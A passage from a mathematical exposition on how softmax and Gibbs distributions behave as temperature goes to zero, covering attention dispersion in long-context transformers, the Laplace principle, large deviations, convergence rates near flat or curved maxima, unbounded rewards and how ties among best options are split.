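exp(−βδ)/n ≤ each weight ≤ exp(βδ)/n.

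Every weight therefore shrinks like 1/n. The theorem extends this to whole transformers with a finite vocabulary. A finite set of token vectors is bounded, continuous layers map closed, bounded sets to closed, bounded sets, and attention outputs are weighted averages, so they stay within the range of the vectors being averaged. The scores in every head therefore have bounds that do not depend on the sequence length.

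The theorem guarantees that all weights are below ε only once n exceeds exp(βδ)/ε. With β = 1 and a range δ of 10, it guarantees weights below 1% above about 2.2 million tokens. By the crossover formula, a single token that leads all the others by 10 would fall below 50% of the weight much earlier, at about 22,000 tokens. The number of tokens needed for dispersion grows exponentially with the range. Veličković and colleagues show that widening the range requires larger network weights, which they argue encourages overfitting.

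Their experiment used a small network with one attention head. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes, and the task was to name the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained the network on sets of 5 to 16 items. At those sizes the head focused cleanly on the right item, but as they repeatedly doubled the set size, its weights became more uniform. At 256 items the accuracy was 81.3%.

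Setting the temperature to zero would make the head sharp again, but on larger sets the wrong item sometimes has the highest score, and argmax would then give the right item no weight. Veličković and colleagues instead lower the temperature by an amount that depends on how spread out the weights are, measured by their entropy. They collected inputs where the right item did not have the highest score, found the temperature that gave it the most weight in each case, and fitted a polynomial to the results. This raised accuracy at 256 items to 82.1% without retraining. The improvement is statistically significant but small. Even with the adjusted temperature, accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 57.7% at 1,024 and 14.0% at 16,384, where guessing would give 10%.

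The decline probably has another cause besides dispersion. For n items, the average gap between the two highest priorities is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384, so the network also has to distinguish closer values as n grows. In a second test, the language model Gemma 2B did better on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks when fine-tuning included the adaptive temperature. Veličković and colleagues nevertheless call the method ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it.

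### Raising β with the length of the input

The crossover formula suggests instead that β should grow like log(n)/Δ if the leading token is ahead by a fixed Δ. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies the scores by s·log n, where each head learns its own s. The top token then keeps nearly all the weight at any length if it leads by more than 1/s, and the weight spreads out if all the scores lie within 1/s of each other. Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. With the scaled scores, the models predicted text better in long contexts and fairly reliably found a planted fact in inputs up to about ten times the training length.

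Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove that log n is the critical growth rate for β in a simplified model. Each token has score 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, and β = γ·log n. The threshold is γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the crossover formula with Δ = 1 − ρ. Below the threshold, every token's output approaches the average of all the tokens, so the outputs become indistinguishable. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so the layer no longer combines information from different tokens. A transformer needs something in between, so attention fails in the zero-temperature limit just as it does with uniform weights.

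Other assumptions about the scores give other rates. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, study transformers before training, when the scores are random and approximately normal. They treat each row of attention weights as a random energy model with correlated energies and find a freezing transition when the standard deviation of the scores is of order √(log n). In their tests, 60-layer models that started with either uniform or frozen attention did not learn.

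In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) place n tokens at random on a sphere in d dimensions and score them by their closeness to a fixed direction. As n grows, more tokens land near the top, and about n·β^(−(d−1)/2) of them score within 1/β of the highest possible score. Isolating the closest token requires this number to be small, so β has to grow faster than n^(2/(d−1)).

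| Scores | Rate at which β must grow to separate the top token |
|---|---|
| One token ahead by a fixed Δ | log(n)/Δ |
| Independent normal scores with variance 1 | √(log n) |
| Closeness to a fixed direction in d dimensions | n^(2/(d−1)) |

In three dimensions the last rate is n. The experiment on finding the highest priority would have the same rate if scores rose in proportion to priority, because n/β items would then lie within 1/β of the top. Multiplying by log n would not be enough.

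Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, derive these differing rates from one rule. For each distance t below the top score, let N(t) be the number of tokens within that distance, including the top one. Suppressing the competitors within t takes a β of about log N(t)/t. The critical scale Λ is the largest of these values over all t. If β grows more slowly than Λ, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes, and if it grows faster, the top token's weight approaches 1. The proof also shows that, for any single list of scores without ties, the top weight is at least 1 − Λ/β once β exceeds Λ.

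They then tested whether log n is the right rate in practice. On inputs two to four times as long as those it was trained on, the language model Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best when β grew roughly as the square of log n or slightly faster. In a small GPT model that learned a separate β for each length, β grew roughly as the square root of log n. The exponents they estimated from the scores alone differed from these by less than 0.3 in all eight comparisons. Nakanishi found logarithmic growth in an experiment similar to the second, but both curves could describe much the same data. Nakanishi's fit included a constant term and theirs did not, and log n only rises from 4.2 to 6.9 over the lengths they fitted, 64 to 1,024.

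Another approach is to replace softmax with a function that can give exactly zero weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses α-entmax, which replaces the entropy bonus with a Tsallis entropy, as in the version of soft k-means whose assignments become exactly hard. With α = 1.5, a token whose score is at least 2 higher than every other token's gets all the weight, however many others there are. One can also reduce the number of competitors. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames dispersion for failures to find documents in inputs of around a million tokens, and tests a method that scores whole documents first and includes only a shortlist in the softmax.

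## What changes when the options form a continuum or rewards have no maximum?

For a finite list, the limit exists because some option attains the highest reward, q gives that option positive probability, and every worse option trails by at least a fixed gap. With infinitely many options, any of these conditions can fail. If the options form a continuum, such as all possible joint angles of a robot arm, q usually gives each single option probability zero. There is usually no fixed gap either, because some options are worse than the best one by arbitrarily small amounts. The rewards may also approach a ceiling that no option attains, or have no ceiling.

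The tilted distribution has the same formula, except that densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. Z(β) is still the average of exp(β·r) under q.

### The Laplace principle

The Laplace principle states that

(1/β) · log Z(β) → r* as β → ∞,

where r* is now the essential supremum of r under q, the smallest number that the reward of a draw from q exceeds with probability zero.

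The proof squeezes Z between two bounds. Rewards above r* have probability zero, so Z(β) is at most exp(β·r*). For the lower bound, choose a small ε > 0 and let A be the set of options whose reward is above r* − ε. By the definition of r*, q(A) is positive. Counting only the options in A, Z(β) is at least q(A)·exp(β·(r* − ε)). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

r* − ε − (1/β) · log(1/q(A)) ≤ (1/β) · log Z(β) ≤ r*.

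For a fixed ε, the logarithmic term on the left goes to zero as β grows, and ε can be arbitrarily small. *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems* (2018) has a proof of this kind.

The essential supremum can be lower than the highest reward. Suppose that q is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and that the reward is r(x) = x, except at x = 1/2, where it is 10. The highest reward is 10, but the essential supremum is 1. Changing the reward at a single point doesn't change any integral, so p_β is the same as it would be without the spike, and it concentrates near x = 1 as β grows. The probability of sampling x = 1/2 is zero at every β. If the spike instead covers an interval of width one billionth, that interval holds about half the probability at β = 2.2.

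A continuous reward cannot have such a spike. If q also gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every option, the essential supremum equals the ordinary one. Mengue and Oliveira (2024), in *Large deviation for Gibbs probabilities at zero temperature and invariant idempotent probabilities*, prove the principle in this form for compact spaces. They also let the reward change with β, as long as it converges uniformly to a continuous function. Uniform convergence is enough because an error of at most ε in the reward changes (1/β)·log Z by at most ε. The errors of order 1/β in the long-run values of Markov decision processes therefore don't affect the limit of (1/β)·log Z, although they can change the limiting probabilities.

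The argument for the gap-free bound on lost reward also works in a continuum. With q restricted to A as the rival distribution, it gives

r* − E[r] ≤ ε + (1/β) · log(1/q(A)).

The bound holds for every ε, so we can choose the ε that makes it smallest. For r(x) = x with a uniform q, q(A) equals ε, so the bound is smallest at ε = 1/β, where it equals (1 + log β)/β. At β = 100 the bound is 0.056, while the true shortfall is 0.010.

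### Concentration near the maximum

To show that low-reward options lose their probability, compare two sets of options. Let B contain those whose reward is at most r* − ε, and let A′ contain those whose reward is above r* − ε/2. The contribution of B to Z is at most exp(β·(r* − ε)), and that of A′ is at least q(A′)·exp(β·(r* − ε/2)). Dividing gives

p_β(B) ≤ exp(−βε/2) / q(A′),

which goes to zero for every ε. Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, proves the same result with ordinary volume on the whole of space in place of q. The total volume is infinite, so he has to assume that exp(r) has a finite integral, and he uses part of the exponent to keep the contribution of remote options finite.

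The argument shows that the rewards of the draws approach r*, but not that the draws themselves approach the set M of maximizers. For example, a reward function could have its maximum at zero and a series of lower peaks, further and further out, whose heights approach that maximum. Hasenpflug, Rudolf and Sprungk (2022), in *Wasserstein convergence rates of increasingly concentrating probability measures*, rule this out with a tail condition, which requires the reward to stay below r* by some positive amount outside any neighbourhood of M. The draws then approach M. A continuous reward on a closed and bounded set always satisfies this condition.

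The continuous case also needs a weaker notion of convergence. If q has a density and there is one best option, p_β gives that option probability zero at every finite β but the limit gives it probability one, so the total variation distance between them is always 1. Weak convergence requires only that the average of every bounded continuous function under p_β converges to its average under the limit. Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, uses weak convergence to study the zero-temperature limit and describes the limiting distribution on M, including how probability is divided when M contains many options.

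### The large-deviation view

Applying the Laplace principle to only part of the space shows how fast a given region loses its probability. The probability of a region is its contribution to Z divided by Z. On a logarithmic scale, the highest reward in the region determines the numerator, and r* determines the denominator. If r is bounded and continuous and q gives positive probability to every neighbourhood, then for any open region

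p_β(region) ≈ exp(−β · (smallest shortfall from r* in the region)).

The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides, divided by β, have the same limit. For example, let r(x) = −x² with a uniform q on the interval from −1 to 1. Outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the smallest shortfall is 0.25. At β = 100, the estimate is exp(−25), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is about nine times the true probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹². But the negative logarithm of the true probability, divided by β, is 0.272, close to the estimate's 0.25. At β = 1,000, it falls to 0.253.

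This is an example of a large deviation principle. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, introduce the idea with averages of random quantities. The probability that a fraction s of n fair coin flips come up heads is roughly exp(−n·I(s)), where

I(s) = log 2 + s · log s + (1 − s) · log(1 − s).

The function I is the rate function. It gives the rate, in nats per flip, at which the probability of each outcome decays exponentially as n grows, and it is zero only at the expected outcome, s = 1/2. The number that multiplies it, here n, is the speed. For the tilted distribution, the speed is β and the rate function is the shortfall r* − r(x). According to Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, physicists had long been calculating rate functions under the name of entropy.

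The highest-reward point in a region determines how fast the region's probability decays as the temperature falls, because the largest exponential outweighs the rest. This estimate cannot hold for every set, since a single point has probability zero whatever its reward. The general definition therefore bounds the probability from above using the region with its boundary, and from below using the region without it.

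The exponential law for finite lists has the same form, with the gap Δ as the smallest shortfall outside M. In a continuum, the smallest shortfall is usually zero, because options just outside M are almost as good as the best. The probability of any region at least a fixed distance from M still falls exponentially if the tail condition holds, but the total probability outside M does not.

Varadhan's lemma, from 1966, covers cases in which the reference distribution also concentrates. Suppose that a sequence of reference distributions satisfies a large deviation principle with speed n and rate function I, and that f is a bounded continuous function. Then

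(1/n) · log E[exp(n·f)] → sup (f − I),

where sup means the highest value or, if none is attained, the lowest ceiling. The rate function counts against the reward, so after tilting, a typical draw maximizes f − I rather than f. If the reference distribution is a fixed q, I is zero wherever q can reach, and the lemma reduces to the Laplace principle.

Suppose the options are all strings of n coin flips, with a uniform reference distribution and a reward of 1 for every head. At inverse temperature β, the typical fraction of heads is the s that maximizes β·s − I(s), where I is the large-deviation rate function for the fraction of heads in fair flips. This gives s = 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which is 73% at β = 1, however long the string. The string with only heads has the highest reward, but at β = 1 and n = 100 its probability is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

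The lemma extends to unbounded f if the contribution to the average from places where f exceeds a level L becomes negligible, on the exponential scale, as L increases. *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles* (2014) states this condition explicitly. The average of n independent normal variables satisfies it with f(a) = k·a, because the rate at which the probability of an average near a decays exponentially in n grows like a², which outweighs k·a. With a fixed q, an unbounded reward never satisfies it, because the options with reward above L contribute at least q(r > L)·exp(β·L), which on the logarithmic scale is at least L.

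### The rate at a smooth maximum

Suppose that the options are points in d-dimensional space, that one point x* has the highest reward, and that the reward curves downwards from it in every direction. Such a maximum is non-degenerate. Close to x*, along suitably chosen axes,

r(x) ≈ r* − ½ · Σ hᵢ·(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²,

where hᵢ > 0 is the curvature along axis i. Multiplying by β and taking the exponential gives the formula for a normal distribution centred on x*, with variance 1/(β·hᵢ) along axis i. The reference density is nearly constant over such a small area, so it cancels if it is continuous and positive at x*. The width of p_β therefore shrinks like 1/√β.

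The expected shortfall along one axis is half the curvature times the variance, which is 1/(2β). The curvature cancels: a sharper peak costs more reward per unit of distance, but the draws stay closer to it. Adding up the axes gives

r* − E[r] ≈ d/(2β).

An average shortfall of 0.01 requires β = 50 in one dimension and β = 50,000 when d = 1,000. With d = 1,000 and every hᵢ equal to 1, each coordinate is typically within 0.0045 of its best value, but the errors across all coordinates add up to a distance of about 0.14 from x*. About 95% of draws at d = 1,000 fall short by between 0.0091 and 0.0109, and the chance of a shortfall below 0.005 is less than 10⁻⁴¹.

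Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, calculate that at low temperature, the probability that a draw falls short of the maximum reward by at most a small amount s is about (βs)^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. For a quadratic reward, the probability that a draw comes within 1/β of the maximum is 84% in one dimension and below 10⁻¹¹³⁴ in 1,000 dimensions.

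Approximations on a logarithmic scale can hide large errors in high dimensions. For example, with d = 1,000 and β = 50,000, the large-deviation estimate of the probability of a shortfall above 0.01 is exp(−500), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, while the true probability is about one half. The estimate is right as β goes to infinity with d fixed, but β = 50,000 is far too small when d = 1,000.

The normal approximation also requires a large β in high dimensions. Statisticians have studied this because the distribution over a model's parameters after n observations has the same form, with n in the role of β. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) gives examples in which the total variation distance from the normal distribution is at least a constant times d/√n. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023) proves an upper bound of the same order, so the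 approximation is reliable when n is much larger than d². Most earlier guarantees required n to be much larger than d³. For d = 1,000, this lowers the requirement from β well above a billion to β well above a million. At β = 50,000, the approximation can be poor unless the reward is close to quadratic.

*Non-convex learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) has a bound on the average shortfall that doesn't rely on the normal approximation or on having a single maximum. It uses ordinary volume as the reference, and for β ≥ 2/m it states that

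r* − E[r] ≤ (d/(2β)) · log[(e·L/m) · (bβ/d + 1)].

L limits how quickly the slope of the reward can change, while m and b make the reward fall at least quadratically far from the origin. The proof bounds the entropy of p_β by that of a normal distribution with the same second moment, and bounds Z from below by replacing the reward with a steeper quadratic. For the reward −½·|x|², L and m are both 1 and b is 0, so the logarithm equals 1 and the bound is exactly d/(2β). If b is 1 instead, the bound is 0.049 for d = 1,000 and β = 50,000, about five times the 0.01 from the approximation.

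### Why the rate is no longer exponential

In a finite list, the gap Δ makes the probability of suboptimal options fall exponentially as β grows, but in a continuum some options always have rewards within 1/β of the maximum. Raising β makes the worst of these negligible. The ones that remain are closer to the maximum, and their probability density is still comparable to the density there.

How fast the mean shortfall from the maximum reward shrinks as β grows depends on how much reference probability lies near the maximum. Suppose the reference probability of falling short by at most s is proportional to s^a for small s. Tilting multiplies the density of shortfalls by exp(−βs), which makes it proportional to s^(a−1)·exp(−βs), a gamma distribution with mean a/β. At a non-degenerate maximum in d dimensions, the options that fall short by at most s fill an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional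 to √s, so a = d/2 and the mean shortfall is d/(2β). If the reward is x on the interval from 0 to 1, the maximum is at the edge, so a = 1 and the mean shortfall is 1/β.

Because p_β keeps narrowing as β increases, its KL divergence from q grows without limit, like (d/2)·log β. With a finite list of options, the divergence levels off at log(1/q(M)). When d = 1,000, each doubling of β halves the average shortfall and adds about 347 nats to the divergence.

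The distance between p_β and its limit also shrinks polynomially, where distance means how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Hasenpflug and colleagues prove that it is at most a constant times 1/√β, even if the maximizers form curves or surfaces. This rate cannot be improved in general, because samples from a normal distribution with variance 1/β typically lie about 1/√β from its centre.

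Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the options they represent always form a finite list, with a gap between the best reward and the next best. This gap is usually too small to matter. For the reward −x²/2 on a grid with spacing 0.001, the gap is 0.0000005, so the grid behaves like a continuum until β reaches the millions. The exponential law applies only after that.

### Flatter maxima

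Some maxima have no curvature in one or more directions. If the reward falls off like x^(2k) in such a direction, with k > 1, the shortfall stays below 1/β out to a distance of β^(−1/(2k)), so the draws spread over that width. In the table, the reference density is constant near the maximum, and the width is the distance at which the shortfall reaches 1/β.

| Shortfall near the maximum | Width | Width at β = 1,000,000 | Average shortfall |
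|---|---|---|---|
| x² | β^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 1/(2β) |
| x⁴ | β^(−1/4) | 0.03 | 1/(4β) |
| x¹⁰ | β^(−1/10) | 0.25 | 1/(10β) |
| exp(−1/x²) | (log β)^(−1/2) | 0.27 | about 1/(2β·log β) |

When the maximum is flatter, the samples give less information about its location, and the sampler loses less reward. Bras mentions that no polynomial can describe the minimum of the function in the last row, because all the function's derivatives at zero are zero.

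Athreya and Hwang published a general theorem in 2010, which Bras restates. It multiplies each coordinate's distance from the maximum by its own power of β. If β times the shortfall, written in the rescaled coordinates, converges to a function g as β grows, then under some technical conditions the distribution of the rescaled draws converges to the one with density proportional to exp(−g). At a non-degenerate maximum, every power is 1/2 and g is quadratic, which gives the normal distribution again. If the shortfall is x² + y⁴, the powers are 1/2 and 1/4, and g is also x² + y⁴. The average shortfall is then 1/(2β) + 1/(4β), with one term from each direction.

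The theorem doesn't give a way to find the powers when the flat directions are not lined up with the axes. Bras gives a procedure that sorts directions by the first even derivative that doesn't vanish along them. It works for maxima whose order, the 2k of the flattest direction, is at most 8. From order 10 on, terms that combine several directions can remain and break the scaling, so he has to assume that they vanish. His result also assumes that g grows without limit in every direction, and he gives a separate method for simple cases where it doesn't.

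### When the limit does not exist

A bounded reward can have a supremum that no option attains. For example, suppose option k (k = 1, 2, 3, …) has reference probability 2^(−k) and reward 1 − 1/k. The Laplace principle holds with r* = 1, and the expected reward approaches 1 as β grows. The most likely option is near √(β/log 2), which is about 12 at β = 100 and 120 at β = 10,000. Each option's probability tends to 0 as probability moves to later options, so p_β has no limit. According to *Under what conditions do Gibbs measures concentrate on the minimizers*, which restates Hwang's results, a weak limit can exist for a continuous reward only if some option attains the optimum.

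With unbounded rewards, what happens depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under q.

Suppose first that rewards under q have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Burenev and colleagues show that the logarithm of the average of exp(β · reward) is then v·β²/2, which is finite for every β. Tilting moves the distribution of rewards up by β·v and leaves its variance unchanged. With v = 1 and β = 10, about 95% of draws have a reward between 8 and 12, although q produces a reward above 8 less than once in 10¹⁵ draws. Because the rewards have no maximum, the distribution keeps moving up without limit as β grows.

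If rewards are exponentially distributed with rate λ, so that the chance of exceeding s is exp(−λs), the tilted distribution exists only for β below λ, and β can't be taken to infinity. For these values of β, multiplying a density proportional to exp(−λs) by exp(βs) gives another exponential distribution, with rate λ − β and mean 1/(λ − β). For λ = 1, the expected reward is therefore 10 at β = 0.9 and 1,000 at β = 0.999. At β = λ the two exponentials cancel, leaving a constant density over an infinite range, which can't be normalized to integrate to one.

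When λ = β = 1, no distribution achieves the best trade-off between reward and divergence. An exponential distribution of rewards with mean m has divergence m − 1 − log m from q, so its net payoff, expected reward minus divergence, is 1 + log m. This grows without limit as m increases, so for any distribution the chooser might pick, there is a better one.

If the rewards are heavy-tailed, the chance of exceeding s falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/s² for s ≥ 1. Weighting by exp(βs) then makes Z infinite for every positive β, so no tilted distribution exists. The same can happen when the reward is a proxy whose errors are heavy-tailed. Many papers exclude such cases by assumption. *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (Litman, 2025), for instance, requires the exponential to decay fast enough for the partition function to be finite.

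When the reference is ordinary volume on an infinite space, Z can also be infinite because β is too small. If the reward is −c·log(1 + |x|) in d dimensions, the density is (1 + |x|)^(−cβ), and its integral is finite only if β exceeds d/c, which means the temperature must be low enough. Kontoyiannis and Meyn assume that the reward falls faster than any multiple of the logarithm, which makes Z finite at every positive temperature.

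Any real system has a largest reward it can represent, so p_β always exists in practice. But this cap doesn't restore normal behaviour at moderate β, which we can see by calculating the β at which the expected reward reaches half the cap. In this table, any reward above the cap counts as equal to it.

| Cap | Normal, variance 1 | Exponential, λ = 1 | Chance of exceeding s is 1/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
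| 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1.0 | 0.00003 |

With normally distributed rewards, raising the cap increases the β needed for draws to get near it. With heavy-tailed rewards, raising the cap lowers the β needed, because the logarithm of the rarity of a reward at the cap grows only like 2·log(cap), more slowly than the cap itself. With a cap of a million, the sampler behaves almost like q at β = 0.00002, but at β = 0.00004 it puts nearly all its probability at or near the cap.

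## Which option wins when several are tied for best?

When several options tie for the highest reward, raising β does not change the odds between them, which equal their odds under the reference distribution q at every temperature. In a finite list, the probability of all other options goes to zero as β grows, so the limiting probability of each option x in the tied set M is q(x)/q(M).

Suppose X and Y tie for best, Z is worse, and their reference probabilities are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. As β grows, the probability of Z goes to zero because its reward is lower, while X and Y end up with 90% and 10%. The reference distribution q alone determines that split. Such ties are common when developers train a language model with pass-or-fail rewards, because all passing answers have the same reward.

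### The tied distribution closest to q

Every distribution on M earns the full r*. The one that p_β converges to has the smallest KL divergence from q. To see why, write q_M for q restricted to M and rescaled, so that q(x) = q(M)·q_M(x) for every x in M. Substituting this into the formula for the divergence gives, for any distribution μ on M,

KL(μ‖q) = log(1/q(M)) + KL(μ‖q_M).

The first term is the same for every μ, and the second is zero only if μ equals q_M. Müller and Cayci prove the same result by setting derivatives to zero.

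This fits the objective that p_β maximizes, which is expected reward minus 1/β times the divergence. Among distributions with equal expected reward, only the divergence penalty differs, and it ranks them in the same order however small 1/β is.

The way tied options share the probability depends on the penalty. Suppose q is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first two options tie for best. The KL penalty keeps their ratio at 3 to 1, so they end up with 0.75 and 0.25. A penalty on the squared distance from q would instead divide the third option's 0.2 equally between them, giving 0.7 and 0.3.

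### Argmax code, duplicates and tiny differences

Argmax functions in software usually return a single option. NumPy's, for example, returns the first maximizer in the list, so with X and Y above, it always picks whichever comes first. The zero-temperature limit depends on q, not on the order of the list.

The two rules also treat duplicate options differently. If q is uniform and A and B tie for best, adding an exact copy of B and keeping q uniform reduces A's probability in the limit from 1/2 to 1/3. The first-maximizer rule still picks A if A comes first.

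If A gets a small extra reward ε, it takes all the probability as β → ∞. The options stay effectively tied until β is about 1/ε, and the switch to A comes later still if q gives A less weight than the other options.

A difference that shrinks as β grows can still affect the limiting probabilities. If A's advantage is c/β for some constant c, it multiplies A's odds by exp(c) at every β, just as a change in q would.

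### Ties in decisions that unfold over time

In a Markov decision process, many policies may earn the highest possible reward. Müller and Cayci prove that the KL-regularized optimum converges to whichever of these has the smallest divergence from the reference policy. Each state's divergence is weighted by how often the policy visits that state, with later visits discounted. They call this limit the generalized maximum entropy optimal policy. If the reference policy is uniform, it is the optimal policy with the highest entropy, weighted the same way.

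To prove this, they compare the regularized optimum with any policy that earns the highest reward. The regularized optimum has at least as high a net payoff and no more reward, so its divergence from the reference policy cannot be larger. This holds at every β, and so also in the limit. The loss in reward goes to zero, so the limit is itself an optimal policy, and no other optimal policy is closer to the reference.

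Restricting the reference policy to the optimal actions in each state can give a different policy from the zero-temperature limit. Suppose an agent goes left or right, then picks one of ten actions to end the episode. All ten actions earn the full reward on the left, but only one does on the right. Both directions are optimal, so restricting a uniform reference policy would give each a probability of 50%. But going right and then acting optimally adds a divergence of log 10 from the reference policy, which the discount factor γ reduces to γ·log 10. The limiting policy therefore goes left with odds of 10^γ to 1, or 89% of the time for γ = 0.9.

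At finite β, this extra penalty lowers the value of going right by about γ·log(10)/β. Because this difference has the form c/β, its effect on the odds remains as β → ∞.

Natural policy gradient without a penalty breaks ties the same way if it runs in continuous time. Starting from the reference policy, it follows the regularized optima as β increases, so it has the same limit. Müller and Cayci contrast this with an earlier analysis of a related algorithm, which showed only that the probability of an optimal action falls no faster than 1/k after k steps, and this is not enough to identify the limit. Ordinary gradient flow can split ties differently. When it is applied directly to the probabilities in the example where q is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the tied options end with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, as they do with the squared-distance penalty.

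### Broad peaks beat narrow ones

When the options form a continuum, q usually gives the set of maximizers M probability zero, so the formula q(x)/q(M) is undefined. Comparing divergences from q can't break the tie either, because every distribution on M then has infinite divergence. Which maximizers win depends on how the reward behaves near them.

Suppose that M consists of finitely many isolated, non-degenerate maxima in d dimensions. By the normal approximation from the previous section, a maximum x* with curvatures h₁, …, h_d contributes to Z approximately

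q(x*) · exp(β·r*) · (2π/β)^(d/2) / √(h₁·h₂·…·h_d),

where q(x*) is now a density. The two middle factors are the same for all tied maxima and cancel. In the limit, each maximum gets a share proportional to q(x*)/√det H, where H is the matrix of curvatures at x* and its determinant is the product of the hᵢ. Hwang derived the limiting distribution in 1980, and Hasenpflug and colleagues give the weights in this form. *Generalized Curie-Weiss Model and Quadratic Pressure in Ergodic Theory* (2016) uses the one-dimensional version for integrals with several maxima, splitting each integral so that every piece contains just one.

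For example, let q be uniform on an interval that contains two equally high peaks, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 100. At β = 100, the draws have a standard deviation of 0.1 near the first peak and 0.01 near the second. The first peak is ten times as wide, so a draw is ten times as likely to land near it. Raising β narrows both peaks by the same factor and leaves these odds unchanged.

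Small differences in curvature add up in high dimensions. If the curvatures differ by 1% in each of 1,000 dimensions, the odds are 1.01^500, or about 145 to 1.

A broad peak can also hold more probability than a slightly higher narrow one over a wide range of temperatures. If the narrow peak in the example were higher by 0.01, it would become the more probable one only when β exceeded log(10)/0.01, or about 230. With curvatures of 1 and 100 in each of 1,000 dimensions, β would have to exceed about 230,000.

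The limit can still be seen as q restricted to the best options if we condition q on the reward being within ε of r*. The options that qualify fill a small ellipsoid around each maximum, with a volume proportional to ε^(d/2)/√det H. As ε shrinks to zero, each ellipsoid's share of the probability approaches the weight given above.

The finer details of a peak's shape matter only at finite β. Hasenpflug and colleagues give an example with one peak at 0, where the reward is −x²·eˣ, and another at 2, where it is −(x − 2)². The curvatures are equal, so each peak's probability tends to one half. At finite β, the probability of the peak at 0 exceeds one half by an amount that shrinks like 1/β, and it is 50.1% at β = 100.

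If one of the tied maxima has no curvature, the probability of sampling near it approaches 1 as β → ∞, but slowly. The odds in favour of a peak that falls off like x⁴ over one that falls off like x² grow like the ratio of their widths, β^(1/4), so they are only about 10 to 1 at β = 10,000.

### Curves and surfaces of tied options

Tied options often form a curve or a surface. For instance, a robot arm with more joints than it needs can hold its hand at the same point with a continuous range of joint angles.

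If the maximizers form a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, the reward falls off only in the d − k directions perpendicular to it. Apart from the common factor exp(β·r*), the surface's contribution to Z then shrinks like β^(−(d−k)/2), so each extra dimension of the surface multiplies its contribution by a factor of √β. Hwang's theorem shows that when the set of maximizers M is a union of smooth, compact surfaces of various dimensions, all the probability in the limit goes to those of the highest dimension.

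Convergence can be slow here too. Suppose M consists of a circle of radius 1 in the plane and a single point some distance away, with a uniform q and curvature 1 throughout. The odds of the circle over the point are about √(2πβ) to 1, so the point's probability is 3.8% at β = 100 and 0.4% at β = 10,000. If the point's reward were 0.01 higher, its probability would approach 1 in the limit, but the circle would remain more probable until β reached about 390.

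On the winning surfaces, the limit's density is proportional to q's density divided by √det H, where H contains only the curvatures perpendicular to the surface. Two rewards with the same maximizers can therefore have different limits, which cannot happen with a finite list of options.

In *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*, De Bortoli and Desolneux (2021) study this effect for rewards such as −‖F(x)‖², where F measures how far x is from satisfying a set of constraints. The maximizers are the points where F is zero, and the weight at each one is inversely proportional to how fast F changes there. If the maximizers again form the unit circle and F = ρ − 1 near it, where ρ is the distance from the origin, the limit is uniform. If instead F = (ρ − 1)·(2 + cos θ), where θ is the angle, the maximizers are the same, but the limit is three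 times as dense at θ = 180° as at θ = 0°.

Statistical physics and image processing often require the microcanonical distribution, which omits this weighting. De Bortoli and Desolneux prove that lowering the temperature does not generally produce this distribution, and construct a reweighted sequence of distributions that does converge to it.

The rule that the highest dimension wins depends on smoothness and on positive curvature in every perpendicular direction. *Laplace Asymptotics near Stratified Minimum Sets* (Ievlev, 2026) covers many cases without these properties. The result depends on the reference probability of falling short of r* by at most t. If this probability behaves like C·t^a for small t near one part of M, that part's contribution to Z is proportional to C·Γ(a + 1)·β^(−a). In the limit, the part with the smallest a receives all the probability. If several parts tie for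 the smallest a, they split the probability in proportion to their values of C.

One of Ievlev's examples is a three-link arm in a plane, rewarded for bringing its hand close to a target. A curve of joint angles reaches the target exactly, and so does one isolated position in which a joint is at the end of its range. Near the isolated position, the reward falls off slowly enough to offset its having one dimension fewer than the curve. Both therefore have the same a, so in the limit the isolated position and the curve as a whole each have positive probability.

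Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, bound how far p_β is from its limit for a family of rewards that depend on an outer setting, such as a hyperparameter. They assume that the maximizers for each setting form a connected, compact surface, and that the surfaces all have the same dimension k. Under further regularity conditions, the average distance that probability has to move to turn p_β into its limit is at most K/√β, with one constant K for the entire family.

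They use this bound to judge each setting by the worst of its tied options according to a second score. The method draws samples from p_β and averages the second score over the worst fraction δ of them. Its error is at most of order δ^(1/k) + 1/(δ·√β). The first term arises because a k-dimensional surface has little area near any particular point, and the second because the temperature is above zero. Reducing both terms to ε takes a β of order ε^(−2(k+1)), so ten times the accuracy requires a β 10,000 times as large on a curve and 10¹² times as large on a five-dimensional surface.

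### When the split never settles

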